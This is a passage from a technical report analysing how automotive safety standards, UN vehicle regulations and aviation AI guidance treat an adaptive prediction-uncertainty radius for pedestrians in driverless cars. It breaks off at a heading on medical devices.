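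The update rule is easy to test in this way because it only adds or subtracts a small length. The code around it is harder to test because it must keep each prediction for 2 seconds, recognise the same woman again and compare the right pair of positions. If a bug made it score the network's 1-second predictions instead, the errors would be smaller, so the circle would shrink to fit them and become too small for 2 seconds ahead. The car's record would still show 99% coverage because it relies on the same wrong scores.

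Annex C of the software part of ISO 26262 covers calibration data, which are parameter values that developers apply after building the software. The standard's examples include adaptation values for an individual vehicle, such as the limit stop of a throttle valve, so it already covers values that differ between two identical cars. Developers must specify which values are valid and protect them against unintended changes, for example with plausibility checks or error-detecting codes. The starting radius, the target α, the step size η and any minimum radius fit this description. The current radius fits less well because the software recalculates it ten times a second, which makes it more like an ordinary program variable.

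Memory errors are harder to detect when the radius adapts. Software can compare a frozen radius with the approved value of 1.2 m at any time, but an adaptive radius has no approved value. An undetected error also persists, because each radius is calculated from the previous one. If an error changed the radius from 1.2 m to 9.2 m, quantile tracking with a step of 0.05 m would need 16,000 hits, or almost 27 minutes, to shrink it back. If an error changed it to 0.2 m, recovery would take about four seconds even if every prediction missed.

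ISO 26262 uses the term "safety mechanism" for a function that detects or controls faults. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) claims that its runtime monitor, FAME, qualifies as one, and notes that the standard requires such mechanisms to be independent and to detect enough of the possible faults. This is the developers' interpretation of the standard. The update rule has a weaker case. It depends on the same tracking software as the predictor, so a tracker that swaps two pedestrians corrupts both the prediction and its score. It also reacts 2 seconds after the prediction, too late for the pedestrian concerned. And it can hide a fault, because if a camera works loose and the errors grow, the rule widens the circle and the car keeps driving with a defective sensor. A developer would need a separate alarm for that, such as one triggered when the radius stays unusually large.

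A more basic difficulty is that ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every error they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They consider the principle of fixing every error unsuitable for perception. If a requirement states that the car must detect a pedestrian within 50 m and locate her to within 1 m along the road, thorough testing will always turn up violations. The example circle is designed to allow some misses. At a target of 1%, it may miss 360 times in an hour with a pedestrian constantly in view, even if the car has no fault.

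ISO 26262 also assumes that the specification is safe. Werling and colleagues point out that driving into a pothole at speed is not a malfunction if nobody specified how the car should respond to potholes. The same applies to a circle that grows too slowly in a street market if nobody specified how fast it must grow there.

### ISO 21448: poor performance without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Slides on vehicle standards by Simkin (2021) list two kinds of insufficiency in its scope: inadequate specification, of the whole vehicle or of one of its electronic elements, and poor performance by an element. The delayed tracker in the street market had both problems. The developer had specified a step size too small to catch up quickly, and the 2-second delay limited how well the tracker could perform with any step size.

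*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, including those they have not yet discovered. If the radius is fixed, a developer can test the car in a street market and put that scenario in one category, but if the radius adapts at runtime, the category depends on where the car has just been. A car that arrives with a radius of 1.6 m might get through the market safely, while an otherwise identical car with a radius of 0.9 m might not.

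A scenario for an adaptive bound must therefore include the starting radius, and a triggering condition can be a sequence, such as ten quiet minutes followed by a crowd. This makes the list of scenarios much longer, but a developer can shorten it by setting a minimum and a maximum radius and testing each scenario from both. Tests from the minimum would show the longest run of misses, and tests from the maximum would show the most needless braking. But setting a maximum also removes the long-run guarantee, as the earlier example of a 2 m cap showed.

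ISO 21448 requires a criterion for how much risk may remain. The target miss rate α cannot serve as this criterion, because most misses harm nobody. The developer also has to estimate how often a pedestrian outside the circle is in the car's path, how often the car then fails to stop in time, and how badly the pedestrian would be hurt. Werling and colleagues note that for highly automated cars the standard suggests dividing the vehicle's permitted risk among its components, but find it vague about how.

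In their example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses her once and the third misses her twice. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car does not react is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops. Path prediction would benefit far less from this approach. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner can fail for different physical reasons, but several predictors running in parallel would probably all be wrong at once when a pedestrian suddenly turns into the road.

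The standard also applies after release, when developers monitor cars in the field and use what they learn to improve the function. Runtime adaptation is a much shorter feedback loop with no people involved, so it cannot replace field monitoring, in which engineers decide what to change and test the change before cars receive it. For example, if the circles in one district stay at 2.5 m for a month, the update rule has adjusted for the errors, but only an engineer can find out that a new tram stop has changed how people cross.

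Researchers have used runtime adaptation as a remedy under ISO 21448. Patel and colleagues cite a study of how cars locate themselves in fog, which proposed recognising poor visibility and using an adaptive Kalman filter. The researchers chose this remedy when applying the standard, whose text may not mention such filters. Annex D.2 of the standard describes concepts for AI safety, which ISO/PAS 8800 extends.

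### ISO/PAS 8800: the AI parts of the vehicle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) keeps the same division. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. According to its introduction, uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document therefore focuses on how to build an assurance argument for the AI parts of a particular vehicle. Its stated scope is mainly machine learning, but excludes the details of specific methods.

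The document uses a causal model to trace insufficiencies to their root causes. The testing company UL gives the example of a training dataset that lacks a type of animal. The triggering condition is such an animal standing on the road, which the model may fail to detect. In the example car, the root cause could be a calibration set with few running children. A running child would then be the triggering condition, and the insufficiency would be a circle that is too small for her.

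The table lists the clauses that matter most for an adaptive bound. The titles are ISO's, and the third column is an interpretation.

| Clause | Title | Possible use for the example car |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.2 | Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty | Set α, a minimum radius and the longest permitted run of misses |
| 9.5.5 | Metrics, measurements and threshold design | Define the error score and the period over which to measure coverage |
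| 11.4.9 | Dataset maintenance | Decide when the 999 calibration errors are out of date |
| 14.5 | Continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument | Check the claims about the circle against data from the fleet |
| 14.6.2 | Technical safety measures | Specify the update rule's limits, its alarms and the fallback |
| 14.8.3 | AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment | Replace the network or change η |

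Some published summaries give more detail than the clause titles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says that developers should derive AI safety requirements from, among other things, insufficiencies they identify during operation. A developer who learns from the fleet that circles lag behind in street markets could add a requirement, such as a limit on consecutive misses. The trade magazine All About Industries (2025) claims that clause 14 mandates continuous safety monitoring. The titles confirm that the clause covers monitoring, but not which parts of it are mandatory.

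Neither online learning nor recalibration appears in any title in the published contents list. ISO's draft of August 2024 also lists the subsections of Annex G, which is informative and so contains no requirements. The subsection on "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" is listed among the measures for training, which suggests that it concerns calibration before release. The subsections on monitoring and modification include "dynamic environment monitoring" and "AI model modification". Either could apply to changes during use, but this is not clear from the titles alone, and the final text may differ from the draft.

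Clause 14.8.3 could matter most. If its title describes a required sequence, a car cannot learn online without supervision, since nobody could re-approve the network after each update while the car is driving. Runtime adaptation does not retrain the network, so the developer could argue that the assessor has already approved the adaptation rule and every radius it can produce. Only a change to the rule or its constants would then need a new approval. An assessor should check this reading against the wording of the clause before relying on it.

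It is also debatable whether the update rule is AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, recommends first deciding which parts ISO 26262 still covers. It places AI models, and the AI system that contains them, under ISO/PAS 8800. By this division, the trajectory network is the model and the update rule is part of the surrounding AI system. Developers could still test the rule as conventional software, but they should apply the clauses on data to the starting radius, because it comes from recorded errors.

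Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the vehicle's permitted risk into error rates for the AI component. For the example car, the process starts once the developer knows that a 1% miss rate is acceptable, but that number is the hardest to justify. Outside ISO, AMLAS is a method for arguing that learned components are safe. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it supports monitoring after release but does not fully address learning or adaptation at runtime.

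### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing complete automated driving systems. It applies to Level 3, where a human must take over on request, and to Level 4, where the system needs no human within its operational design domain. Its published scope includes activities after deployment but does not mention changes a vehicle makes to itself. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so it is the first place to look for guidance on the example car's predictor. The published scope exempts systems that were in operation or under development before the document appeared, so a developer who began work on an adaptive bound in 2023 could disregard ISO/TS 5083.

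UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. It lists many topics that the developer has to consider in the argument, including machine learning and changes after release, but does not prescribe a design or a test method. For runtime adaptation, the developer would have to show that the argument holds for every radius the rule can produce, which is feasible because a radius is a single number and the developer can limit its range. For online learning, the argument would have to hold for every network that training in the car could produce, and nobody can list or test them all.

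UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. With quantile tracking, coverage would be a poor indicator for a claim that the circle contains the pedestrian in 99% of predictions. The rule pushes the miss rate towards 1% almost whatever happens on the street, so a fleet could report 99% coverage while its pedestrian predictions became steadily worse.

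The radius is more informative, because a circle that keeps growing means the predictions are getting worse. Other useful indicators would be the longest run of misses, how far outside the circle pedestrians end up, and the number of emergency stops. The update rule does not directly control any of these, so they can reveal problems that are not visible in the coverage figure.

### Which standard covers which failure

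A circle that is too small can result from several failures, and the cause determines which standard applies.

| Failure | Example | Standard for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault in the update rule | The code scores 1-second predictions instead of 2-second ones | ISO 26262 |
| Hardware fault | A memory error turns 1.2 m into 0.2 m | ISO 26262 |
| Correct rule, shifted data | 37 predictions in a row miss in the street market | ISO 21448 |
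| Wrong starting calibration through a mistake | Somebody enters 0.12 m instead of 1.2 m | ISO 26262, calibration data |
| Wrong starting calibration through poor data | The 999 encounters include hardly any running children | ISO 21448, with the data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies wherever the faulty part belongs to an AI system. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover all five rows because they deal with the safety of the whole vehicle, whatever the cause.

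The two kinds of wrong calibration need different remedies. A second engineer or an automatic check can catch a misplaced decimal point, but no check of the software will reveal that children are missing from the data, because the software applies the formula correctly. Runtime adaptation would eventually correct both errors, whereas a frozen radius would stay wrong until somebody noticed. Starting from 0.12 m, quantile tracking reaches 1.2 m after 22 misses, or about four seconds if every prediction misses. But the adaptive car corrects its radius only after its predictions have been wrong about real people on a public road, so the developer still has to get the starting value right.

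Some failures fit more than one row. If the developer chose a step size of 0.05 m after careful tests and the predictor still adapts too slowly, the specification was insufficient and ISO 21448 applies. If the tests called for 0.5 m and somebody entered 0.05 m, the wrong value is a fault under ISO 26262. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so the assessor needs the development records as well as the car's data to identify the mistake.

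The division between the standards is easier to manage when a driver is on board. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter prevents violent steering. Developers build the limiter to ASIL D under ISO 26262, and the driver corrects gentler errors. Test drives can then demonstrate under ISO 21448 that the system meets a modest remaining target, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. A minimum radius would be a similar limiter for the example car, since it takes a single comparison and engineers can verify it thoroughly. But a minimum of 1.2 m does not protect a pedestrian who ends up 2 m from her predicted position, and there is no driver to brake for her. The predictor and the rest of the automated system have to meet the whole remaining target, which is far stricter than one failure in 1,000 hours.

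### What ISO is revising

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a series of full international standards on the same subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for machine learning. Neither project's scope mentions components that change in use. A specific requirement on recalibration seems more likely in one of the later parts, which could be years away.

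Practical guidance may arrive sooner. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has worked through a use case that sets out the objectives and requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project called *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which began in June 2026 and should lead to an ISO technical report. A second edition of ISO/TS 5083 is at the working-draft stage, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*.

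China is leading another ISO project, with an American co-leader and experts from Germany, France, Japan and other countries. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI announced it in September 2026 in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told CRI that existing principles need to become measurable targets and practical safeguards. The project covers monitoring in operation and the risks of developing a model further. CRI gives no ISO number and does not connect the project with the new ISO 8800 series.

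Li named a maximum failure rate of one per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would have to divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. Werling and colleagues find that the existing standards lack this step. With a pedestrian constantly in view, the example car would make 360 million predictions in 10,000 hours, and a target miss rate of 1% would allow 3.6 million misses. Li's limit would allow at most one of those misses to lead to a failure.

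If the predictor received a tenth of the allowance, its limit would be one failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours of test driving without a failure. CRI does not define a failure, and the target would be much stricter if every emergency stop counted than if only collisions did.

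## Do vehicle regulations allow a bound that changes in the vehicle?

Regulators have not settled this yet. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, and a law firm's summary says they assume that the software does not learn in the car. A network that retrains itself while driving would conflict with that assumption, but a fixed rule that only adjusts the radius of a circular bound might not. It depends on whether regulators care about changes in the software or changes in how the vehicle drives.

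### The framework of June 2026

WP.29, a forum of governments at the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets vehicle rules for much of the world. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two regulations, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 (UN R185) is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) has the same technical requirements and is a model from which countries write their own rules.

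According to a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones on the legal website Mondaq, the requirements apply to any system that does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), from Level 3 upwards. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk over the vehicle's whole life. It must also submit a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report what goes wrong.

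According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits an adaptive bound better than a fixed test would, because a safety case can cover the whole range of radii.

The general standard is that the system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to the draft because nobody can yet measure this and the draft did not specify how many test scenarios are enough. The developer of the example car therefore cannot tell from the standard whether a target miss rate of 1% is acceptable. The plain update rule does have a weakness by this standard, because it widens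 the circle only after someone has been outside it, whereas a careful driver slows down beside a school before any child does something unexpected.

The draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It made no allowance for rare cases, and the Alliance called the requirement unachievable. A miss is not itself a collision, so a target miss rate above zero does not break the requirement, but a developer could not defend a collision by showing that the miss rate was on target.

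Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. If the circle stays too large after a street market, the reports might therefore include needless emergency stops. A circle that is too small may not show up in the reports until somebody is hurt or the car brakes at the last moment. The European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs to a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The researchers tested several measures on recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, they could identify the crash in about 88% of cases from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and in about 83% from the time left before a collision. Measures like these could serve as safety performance indicators for an adaptive bound.

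### Who has to comply, and when

UN R185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A vehicle type that one party approves can be sold in the others without a second approval. R185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around 30 January 2027 and be binding on every party except those that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it.

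GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties also include the United States, Canada and China. Those three, the EU and Japan were among the twelve parties that voted for it on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must give written reasons if it finds that it cannot. Transport Canada likewise states that Canada must develop national rules that include all or part of GTR 26.

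In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance supported GTR 26 but argued that the regulation's review of the safety case before sale amounts to type approval, and that NHTSA lacks both the legal authority and the technical means for this. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027.

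Who decides whether an adaptive bound is acceptable will depend on the country. In Germany, an approval authority would have to accept the developer's argument before the car goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer would judge its own compliance with whatever rule NHTSA eventually writes, and NHTSA could challenge that judgement later.

### The statement on artificial intelligence

Bennett Jones lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the requirements, but the sentence under that heading describes only an assumption that the system does no "online, in-vehicle learning that changes driving behaviour in real time". In its conclusions, the firm again describes a prohibition, stating that automated driving systems cannot rely on real-time learning.

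The statement's legal effect depends on where it appears in the regulation. If it is a requirement, an authority can refuse to approve a car that violates it. If it is part of the explanation of how the regulation came about, it describes the kind of system the drafters had in mind. It would then not forbid a car that learns, but the developer could hardly argue that the regulation's tests and audits were designed for such a car.

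There is some evidence that the statement is explanatory. A global technical regulation includes a statement of technical rationale and justification as well as its requirements, and UN Regulations have no equivalent part. In December 2025, CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, and OICA, which represents carmakers worldwide, submitted *ADS* (2025), whose full title continues "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists the paper as related to the draft of GTR 26, along with a proposal to amend the section on costs and benefits, which is also explanatory. UNECE's corresponding list for UN R185 includes several papers from the same series but not this one. The two texts share their technical requirements, so a change to a requirement should have affected both.

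This evidence is circumstantial, because a paper's absence from a list does not prove anything about the text. A developer who wants to use runtime adaptation should check whether the sentence appears in both adopted documents, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 for UN R185 and 2026/139 for GTR 26, and whether it is worded as an obligation.

The effect of the industry's clarification is also unclear, because the registry records its title, date and second revision but not how it changed the wording. The industry had little reason to oppose a limit on retraining in the car, because it had already accepted one in principle. In September 2022, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), OICA's expert agreed with the motoring federation FIA about online learning and supported the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects an approved function. CLEPA and OICA's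 *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) described a practice of developing software, testing it, freezing it and only then deploying it, which an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised when the two associations presented the paper. The associations may have wanted to keep ordinary adaptive functions out of the statement, but this is a guess.

Even a clear prohibition might be hard to enforce. In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported that UN R185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. If the statement on AI is one of them, each authority would have to work out for itself how to check that a car does not learn.

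### Does adaptation count as learning?

The statement can be interpreted strictly or narrowly. UN R185 is not yet in force, so no authority can have approved a car under it.

On the strict reading, a changing bound matters because it changes how the car drives. Suppose the side of the example car would pass 1.4 m from the point where the network predicts a man will be. With a radius of 1.2 m, the car drives on. If several misses earlier in the street have raised the radius to 1.6 m, the car brakes for the same man. The car has collected data, changed a number and driven differently as a result, all in real time. Researchers call the step size in rules that update the radius this way a learning rate. A reduced radius would worry a regulator more. If driving in a quiet suburb has reduced it to 0.9 m, the car will pass 1 m from a person's predicted position, although it would have braked for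 her on the day of its approval.

On the narrow reading, only training counts as learning, and applying an update rule is not training. The rule is ordinary tested software, like a Kalman filter, which also changes its uncertainty estimate with every measurement. Two cars that start with the same radius and observe the same errors always end up with the same radius, so a laboratory can reproduce any radius that occurs on the road.

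A UN paper on AI in automotive safety systems supports the narrow reading. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, continuous learning is incremental training of an AI system during operation, and regulated safety systems are not trained this way in the field. Runtime adaptation is not learning by that definition. However, the paper describes how the industry uses AI and is not a regulation, so an authority would not have to adopt its definition for UN R185.

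The strict reading covers far too much. Electronic stability control estimates how slippery the road is and brakes accordingly, so it also changes how a car drives using data from the car itself. This is not usually called learning, and regulators have approved it for decades. A supporter of the strict reading could reply that stability control responds to the current road surface, while an adaptive bound uses prediction errors from earlier pedestrians to set the bound for the next one. That distinction could also apply to an adaptive Kalman filter, which re-estimates its own noise settings, so the comparison with Kalman filters is less reassuring than it first seems.

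The narrow reading also has a problem, because online learning follows a fixed rule too. Developers can test the training code, and if the same network starts from the same weights and receives the same data in the same order, it can end up with the same new weights. A rule that adjusts a radius differs from online learning in how much it can change, since a developer can test the car at both ends of the radius's range but cannot test every network that training might produce.

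The narrow reading is therefore convincing only if the radius has limits. In the street market, quantile tracking with a step of 0.5 m produced a 12 m circle, which changes the car's behavior so much that it hardly matters whether the process is called learning. A developer could strengthen the argument by setting the minimum radius to the approved 1.2 m, so that adaptation can only make the car more cautious than it was at approval, and by resetting the radius to that value at the start of every trip. These measures would not satisfy a regulator who objects to any change, but the minimum rules out the most dangerous kind of change, and the reset prevents one day's errors from affecting the next day's driving.

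The risks that regulators associate with learning also differ from those of an adaptive bound. In June 2026 Canada commented on a draft UN reference document about AI in vehicle safety systems and added risks such as "catastrophic forgetting", according to UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This happens when a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. An adaptive bound changes a radius, not a learned skill such as recognising a child on a bicycle. After a few quiet minutes, however, the radius can lose the extra width it gained in a market, which is a milder form of the same problem.

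The two readings give different results only for designs in which a fixed rule changes the bound and nothing is retrained.

| Design | Strict reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, and a bound that depends only on the input | Not learning | Not learning |
| Frozen network, and a fixed rule that widens and narrows the circle | Learning | Not learning |
| The same rule, with the approved radius as a minimum | Learning, but only towards caution | Not learning |
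| Conformal PID control with a scorecaster that retrains in use | Learning | Learning |
| Network that retrains in the car | Learning | Learning |

The designs by Zhou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues belong with the last two rows, because both also change their models during operation. A carmaker's copy of either design would conflict with the statement under both readings, although the update rule itself might be acceptable.

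### Certified functions and software updates

Older UN documents focus instead on whether the software is still what the authority approved. In June 2024, WP.29 adopted guidance on AI in road vehicles, numbered WP.29/1182. According to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the guidance recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates arising from AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

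The document has little legal force. Its drafters replaced "resolution" in the title with "guidance document" to reflect how immature the text was. Canada and the European Commission thought WP.29 did not need to endorse it, because it would keep changing with the technology. The document still indicates what an authority is likely to ask.

Whether a change in an adaptive bound counts as a modification depends on how the developer describes the function in the application. If the certified function is "keep clear of a 1.2 m circle", a circle of 1.6 m is a modification, and arguably a significant one. If it is "keep clear of a circle that this rule sets between 1.2 m and 2.5 m", every radius in that range is part of the certified function. The second description requires more evidence, because the developer has to show that the car is safe at 1.2 m in a crowd and that it does not cause rear-end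 collisions by braking constantly at 2.5 m. The evidence would also have to cover how fast the radius can change.

UN Regulation No. 156 (UN R156) requires manufacturers to run a management system for software updates. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to configuration parameters. A network retrained at headquarters and sent to the cars is a new version. According to the UN paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the manufacturer must then verify and validate the system again, have it reassessed, and distribute it under UN R156.

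A radius that changes in the car involves no package and no new version, so UN R156 does not seem to apply to it, although this too is an interpretation. If engineers study a year of fleet data and decide that all cars should start at 1.6 m instead of 1.2 m, they are changing a configuration parameter and need to follow the update procedure, even though people have checked the new value. A car that reaches 1.6 m by itself after a few misses would need no procedure. This difference makes sense only if the original approval covered the rule for changing the radius thoroughly enough to replace the checks that an update would have received. Changing the step size, the target miss rate or the limits would still be an update.

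### Rules in the EU and China

In August 2022, before the UN had acted, the European Commission (2022) adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Regulation 2026/481 has since amended it. The example car has no driver, so these rules would be the starting point for approval in the EU. Bennett Jones expects the EU to add UN R185 to its framework soon, which would make compliance a condition for selling cars at Level 3 and above. The EU's AI Act applies to cars mainly through vehicle legislation of this kind. The scope of Regulation 2022/1426 does not settle whether a bound may change in use, so a developer would have to check the amended annexes and ask the approval authority.

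China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January 2026, China's representative told UNECE's working party on automated vehicles that the national rules built on the draft of GTR 26 and added more detailed provisions. If the Chinese rules also include the statement on AI as a requirement, the strict reading could have consequences in China that it would not have elsewhere. A developer who plans to sell the same car in China and elsewhere should check this early, because a developer who has to remove runtime adaptation late must then choose and justify a fixed radius.

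The Chinese standard requires a Level 4 car that begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre to switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, either at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The developer of an adaptive bound would have to decide when poor predictions count as a failure. The developer could set a fixed threshold, such as 30 seconds at the maximum radius, after which the car would begin the manoeuvre.

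### What could settle the question

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's organisation instead of through technical requirements. Under the plan, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring in operation. It would complement the management systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would not need special tests for AI products or repeat approvals for model updates.

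The Dutch plan would be a considerable change from the 2024 guidance, under which developers must return to certification after a significant modification. It would matter less whether a runtime adaptation rule counts as learning. An auditor would ask how the manufacturer chose the limits of the radius, who may change them, and who notices when the circles in one city keep growing. But good procedures can still produce a circle that is too small. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected similarly to the safety management system in GTR 26, arguing that regulating a process does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. The plan is so far only a presentation to a working group.

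Japan's paper of October 2026 raises concerns about a different kind of system, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It lists limited insight into how such a model decides, and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. A separate update rule avoids most of these problems because anyone can read it. Reproducibility remains a smaller problem, because investigators who replay a crash with the approved starting radius could see the car brake when it actually drove on. The manufacturer can prevent this by recording the radius and the error score for every prediction. A car with a single model might have no separate circle to adjust, and the manufacturer could not then base its argument on a fixed rule outside the network.

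Two UN documents could settle this question. A guide to interpreting UN R185 and GTR 26 is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The working group that maintains both regulations also lists "software parameter adaptation" for its next phase, separately from system updates and end-to-end AI. This could refer to a radius that changes in use, or equally to settings that a manufacturer adjusts for another country or car model. The group expects intermediate drafts of its amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a developer who applies for approval in 2027 will probably have to agree on an interpretation with the authority first.

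## How do aviation, medicine and industry treat components that change in use?

Aviation guidance accepts only models that stay frozen after approval, while US medical-device law lets manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance. The EU AI Act also allows changes planned in advance, and it requires safeguards when a system's outputs can influence the data it later learns from. Most of these rules are about models that learn, so they don't quite fit a frozen network whose uncertainty estimates adjust at runtime.

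### Aviation: frozen models only

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its current guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, but it is not law. It covers models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval, and it excludes online learning.

That does not clearly exclude runtime adaptation. EASA assesses an "AI/ML constituent", which contains the trained model and the conventional software that processes data before and after it. In the example car, the update rule could arguably count as conventional software that processes the frozen network's output. A developer would still have to meet EASA's other expectations, including that performance figures give a conservative estimate of how often the constituent fails. The long-run miss rate of an adaptive circle would not meet this expectation, because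 it averages over quiet and crowded streets.

EASA expects some models to estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs. It suggests that monitoring functions could use these estimates to support the safety case or to supply data for safety assessment during operation. The example car uses its circle for a more demanding purpose, since the circle's size directly determines when the car brakes.

Developers must also list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory (noise in the data) or epistemic (gaps in what the model has learned). They must reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assess its effect on the whole system. They address epistemic uncertainty through the training process and its data. An adaptive circle responds to both kinds in the same way, so it could keep widening to cover a gap in the training data that EASA expects the developer to close.

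The guidance also limits how critical a machine learning component may be. Aircraft software has a development assurance level from A to E, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic and B for those where it could be hazardous. For now, EASA accepts no supervised learning at levels A or B. Similar limits for cars would probably rule out the pedestrian predictor even if its circle never changed, because its failure could kill someone.

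EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the proposal limits criticality at first and excludes adaptive or continuous learning from safety-related AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that a second proposal was due in 2026, but EASA's (2026) overview for a September conference lists only the first.

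In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the guidance and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate without a human present and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can train such a model in a simulator and then freeze it, so including reinforcement learning does not imply that EASA will accept learning in flight.

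SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US aviation authority, describes a draft industry standard that the two bodies are writing together. The standard's first issue similarly covers only "non-adaptive" models trained offline on labelled data, up to level C. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, a scheme that does not fit a network that retrains itself.

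How standards apply to an adaptive circle could depend on where the developer draws a boundary. The draft treats the model and the data processing needed to run it as a single unit. If that unit includes the update rule, it adapts and seems to fall outside the standard, whereas existing software standards apply to an update rule kept outside the unit. The car would behave identically either way, so an assessor should not accept the boundary alone as a safety argument.

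Meeting the standard might not be enough for approval in Europe. For air traffic control software, its draft allows machine learning up to software assurance level 2, where 1 is the strictest, but EASA's 2024 guidance excludes levels 1 and 2.

The standard is also late. Its publication date has moved from the end of 2024 to June 2026, and EUROCAE's WG-114 now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but none of the documents on its list is specifically about learning in operation.

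Certified satellite receivers recalculate their bounds throughout a flight, so aviation certification does not rule out changing bounds in themselves. A developer of runtime adaptation could cite these receivers as a precedent for approving a formula instead of a fixed number, but not for approving a formula that relies on the vehicle's own recent errors.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

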